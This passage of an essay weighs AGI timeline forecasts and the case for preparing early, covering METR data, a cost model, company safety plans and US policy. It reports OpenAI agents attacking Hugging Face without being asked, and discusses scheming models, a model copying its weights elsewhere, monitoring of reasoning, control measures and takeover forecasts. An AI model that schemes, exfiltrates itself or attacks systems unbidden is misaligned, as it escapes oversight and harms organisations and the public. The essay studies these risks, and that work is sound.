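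The growth rate is a more serious problem for forecasts of 2027. Naam finds that from June to October OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario in *AI 2027* would imply. These usage data cover only one company over four months. They can also hide progress, because people give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, so its success rate may stay flat even as it improves. But if AI were rapidly becoming able to replace researchers, one would expect faster growth in task length.

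METR and Naam can both be right about the present. An agent that reliably handles 15-minute tasks can speed up a researcher a lot, especially if she runs several at once and checks their work. METR also found that AI helps mostly as an assistant. A superhuman AI researcher, however, would have to run months-long projects without people. Going from 16 minutes to a 167-hour working month takes 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that would take about three years, until late 2029. To get there in 2027, real task lengths would have to grow much faster than they have at OpenAI.

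Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks would help show whether its researchers are unusually far ahead or its index overstates their progress.

### Other forecasters' dates

METR's assessment changed many people's forecasts, but not all of them concern the same thing.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
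|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Superintelligence | More likely than before within one to two years |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said he had been seriously wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6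 to 12 months. The takeover forecast is about a possible loss of human control, so it can't be compared directly with a date for AGI.

In 2011, Shane Legg forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which once looked extreme. His date now falls in the middle of these dates, though nobody yet knows if any of them is right. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because it also serves to motivate staff and attract investors.

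AI Futures' dates also assume that companies do not deliberately slow down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

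## The argument for planning for early arrival

Nobody has to believe that AGI will probably arrive soon to think that governments and companies should start preparing for it now. The usual argument has three premises:

1. There is a real chance that AGI will arrive early, say within five years.
2. If it arrives and nobody is prepared, the damage will be very large.
3. The most important preparations take years, so they can't wait until the date is known.

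Preparation should therefore begin while the date is uncertain, provided that it works and costs less than the damage it is expected to prevent. People often leave out the condition about cost, though many of the disagreements are about it.

The strength of the first premise depends on the forecaster. The AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, whereas the median expert's answers on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

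Amodei supports the third premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### When preparing pays

Suppose a country can spend $5 billion now on preparing for AGI, and there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within five years. If it does, the country will lose $200 billion if it is unprepared and $80 billion if it is prepared. If AGI arrives later, the country will have time to prepare then, so the $5 billion will have been wasted.

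| | AGI within five years (10%) | AGI later (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | $85 billion | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Wait | $200 billion | Nothing | $20 billion |

Preparing is cheaper on average, although nine times out of ten the country will regret the expense. In general, preparing pays if

$$p \times D > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of early arrival, $D$ is the damage that preparation prevents and $C$ is its cost. Here $D$ is $120 billion, so preparing pays whenever $p$ is above about 4%. Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the result.

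| Change to the example | Prepare now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of early arrival is 2% | $6.6 billion | $4 billion |
| Preparation prevents only $12 billion of the damage | $23.8 billion | $20 billion |
| Preparation costs $15 billion | $23 billion | $20 billion |
| A rushed effort, once the date is known, works equally well for $10 billion | $13 billion | $9 billion |

The last row shows why the third premise matters. If a country could buy the same protection at short notice, it should wait, even if waiting doubled the price.

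The table cannot settle a real dispute, because nobody has measured the damage. Multiplying both damage figures by a thousand, to allow for a catastrophe, makes preparing worthwhile at a probability of 0.004%. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution. It also ignores the chance that a precaution makes things worse, which is equally important when the possible loss is so large.

### How the argument changed as forecasts moved

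Sam Altman made an early version of the argument, without giving dates, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He admitted that progress could still stall. He said OpenAI would release stronger models gradually so that people and institutions had time to adjust, and he thought companies like his should submit to independent audits before each release. He left more demanding steps for later, saying that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review a system before its training began, and for the leading developers to limit growth in the computation they used. He also expected that developers would have to slow down together at critical moments.

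The later promises had no dates or definite conditions, so it was hard to say when OpenAI would have to keep them. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Others thought even this much planning was premature. *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (Bashir, 2023) argues that models like ChatGPT still had fundamental limitations.

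In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagined a company that fully believed it would build AGI by 2027. The company would carry out any plan he gave it, but would accept a delay of no more than three months. His own median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027 and to automate more than 95% of economically valuable tasks by 2029. He asked people with later medians to give this timeline at least a 10% chance, which he considered enough to require a plan.

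Hobbhahn set two minimum goals for the moment when AI can replace a top researcher:

- The company must protect the model's weights so well that thieves cannot steal them and the model cannot copy itself elsewhere.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own.

To meet the second goal, he wanted companies to keep building models whose written reasoning people can read, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use. Other programs would monitor that reasoning for signs of deception. If readable reasoning proved impossible, companies should rely on control, which means limiting what a model can do so that it could not cause a disaster even if it tried. Hobbhahn did not think this plan was enough, and compared it to adding brakes to a car without considering seat belts or airbags. A commenter on the same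 post pointed out that he had assumed governments would not react in time, so his plan left out work that might make them react sooner or more sensibly.

His schedule was somewhat early. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026, but early that year METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, April 2025) that sceptics had also moved their dates earlier. She recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of just over 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. At the time, she says, it was reasonable for some people to urge preparing for advanced AI within a couple of decades and for others to call this a waste of time. By 2025, many people known for doubting early dates expected human-level AI within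 20 years. Even Ege Erdil's median date for automating remote work was 2045, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

Toner concluded that work on technical safeguards and policy should begin immediately. Her point is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AGI as science fiction, but it does not show that the work is urgent. Someone confident that AGI will arrive in 2045 could wait five years, learn more and still have 15 years to prepare.

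In a safety plan from the same month, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers considered it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore preferred safeguards that developers could add to existing training methods at short notice. They proposed limiting misuse by restricting who can use dangerous abilities and monitoring for attempts to use them. To guard against models with harmful goals, they proposed better training, in which AI helps people check other AI, and treating a model inside the company as a possibly untrustworthy employee.

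By September 2026, Dario Amodei had gone from asking only for safeguards to also calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

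His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He gave no dates for the second and third steps, but thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

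Amodei also thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This complicates the third premise. Passing a law or securing a data centre takes years and can start early, but some safety research is only possible once fairly dangerous models exist. If he is right, extra time is most useful just before AGI arrives, and people need to know roughly when that will be in order to use it.

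### What governments and companies have adopted

The US defence act for 2026 is unusual in mentioning AGI by name. It required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and how the military should respond. The committee's report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027. This provision requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI but places no duty on AI companies.

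Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee these measures. Nobody can enforce the accord, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor or standard method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

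The accord's title also suggests more foresight than there was. An executive order issued the same day told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase doesn't mean that the government expects machines to surpass people by any particular date.

In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It is considering whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, told CNBC that officials would not just wait for companies to say they had done their work (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's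 appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei wants regulators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

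If a company finished a better model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up 8% of each cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait between a third and a half. Progress would slow by less than these shares, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

The evaluators may also see less than Amodei first promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies are giving them less access than an employee has, to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would have much effect on a company determined to write a misleading one.

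In June, OpenAI asked for a national law in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, arguing that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise the job requires. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal came out alongside a bipartisan draft bill and in the same week as a White House executive order on advanced AI.

Amodei set out his own proposals for a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026) describes the proposals in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a leading model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. The law would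 also require embedded evaluators, a waiting period like Anthropic's, and some limit on the pace of progress across the industry.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. But Trump opposes broad regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding him would probably take many Republican votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stronger bill that would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

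### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that AI could overwhelm society within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, most slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people. Society should therefore have time to adapt, they argue, even if the models improve quickly.

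They therefore oppose drastic measures such as limiting who may build powerful models. Such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and fail as soon as one developer broke them. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, for example through better protection against hacking.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for jobs. A hospital that could replace half its staff with AI would still have to deal with its insurers, regulators, patients and computer systems, and that delay would give the government some years to respond. The argument is weaker for AI research, where the people who build a new model can start using it the same day. Slow adoption also gives little protection against attacks, because AI agents can hack an organization whether or not it uses them, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

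Building resilience is a way of preparing, and it also takes years, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of the case for starting early while rejecting the measures that others propose.

### False alarms and premature rules

A warning that turns out to be wrong makes people less willing to believe the next one. In the invented example, suppose this loss of trust costs the country a further $10 billion if it prepares and AGI does not arrive. AGI does not arrive 90% of the time, so the average cost of preparing rises by $9 billion, from $13 billion to $22 billion. Waiting, at $20 billion, is then cheaper. Giving a probability instead of a year may reduce the loss of trust, although many people will still consider a 10% forecast mistaken if AGI does not arrive.

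Rules can also target the wrong thing. A law based on Altman's 2023 idea of limiting the growth of training computation would have been out of date within two years, because reasoning models improved largely by using more computation to answer each question. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, since it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and someone would have to decide which models qualify.

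Rules that slow one country down might help its rivals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, called slowing down "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Amodei replies that the US can take the time to be careful if it also stops China from buying advanced chips, renting data centres and stealing models. That answer depends on how well the controls work. The objection doesn't apply to measures like securing model weights, which would make it harder for China to catch up.

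### Forecasts from companies with something to sell

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that people should ignore what the heads of AI companies say about dates, just as they ignore cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency and tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Early dates attract investors. Amodei's first essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions that some people read it as marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that companies urging caution were still raising money for larger models.

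The tobacco comparison better supports the opposite conclusion, because tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies say that theirs may be. Hobbhahn also notes that some people who left these companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, still expect AGI soon even though they have less reason to exaggerate. The first premise doesn't depend on company forecasts, since the academic researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey estimated a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

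Companies' self-interest is a better reason to be suspicious of the remedies they propose. A rule that slows every developer by the same amount protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a rule could still be a good one, but this is a good reason to have people outside the industry write it.

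### Measures for early and late arrival

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically as AI takes over AI research. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. It recommends no particular policy, but readers can use its three paths to sort the proposals.

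| Measure | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps the most dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states | Still useful, because weaker models are also worth stealing |
| Defending hospitals, banks and power grids against hacking | Urgent | Still useful, because today's agents can already break into systems |
| Outside evaluators and compulsory incident reports | Lets governments find out quickly what is happening inside companies | Provides evidence for better rules |
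| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model does AI research | Gives people time to test it when progress is fastest | Delays useful work for little benefit |
| Training many more safety researchers and regulators | Too late for most of them | Very useful |

The first three measures make sense on either date, so most of the money spent on them would be justified even if AGI arrived late. If $4 billion of the invented country's $5 billion bought protection it needed anyway, preparing for AGI would add only $1 billion in cost and would be worthwhile at any probability of early arrival above 0.8%.

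A commenter in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should work on early arrival, even though the date is uncertain, because few people are doing this work, an early AGI would be more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. These are reasons for individuals to favour urgent projects, but a government can pursue both urgent and longer-term projects, and it will need trained regulators whenever AGI arrives.

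The waiting period is the hardest case because its value depends heavily on the date. Congress could pass the law now but have it take effect only when independent evaluators find that AI has, for example, doubled the pace of AI research. If progress stalled, the rule would never apply. But METR's staff could not agree on how much faster progress had become, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could dispute the measurement for months.
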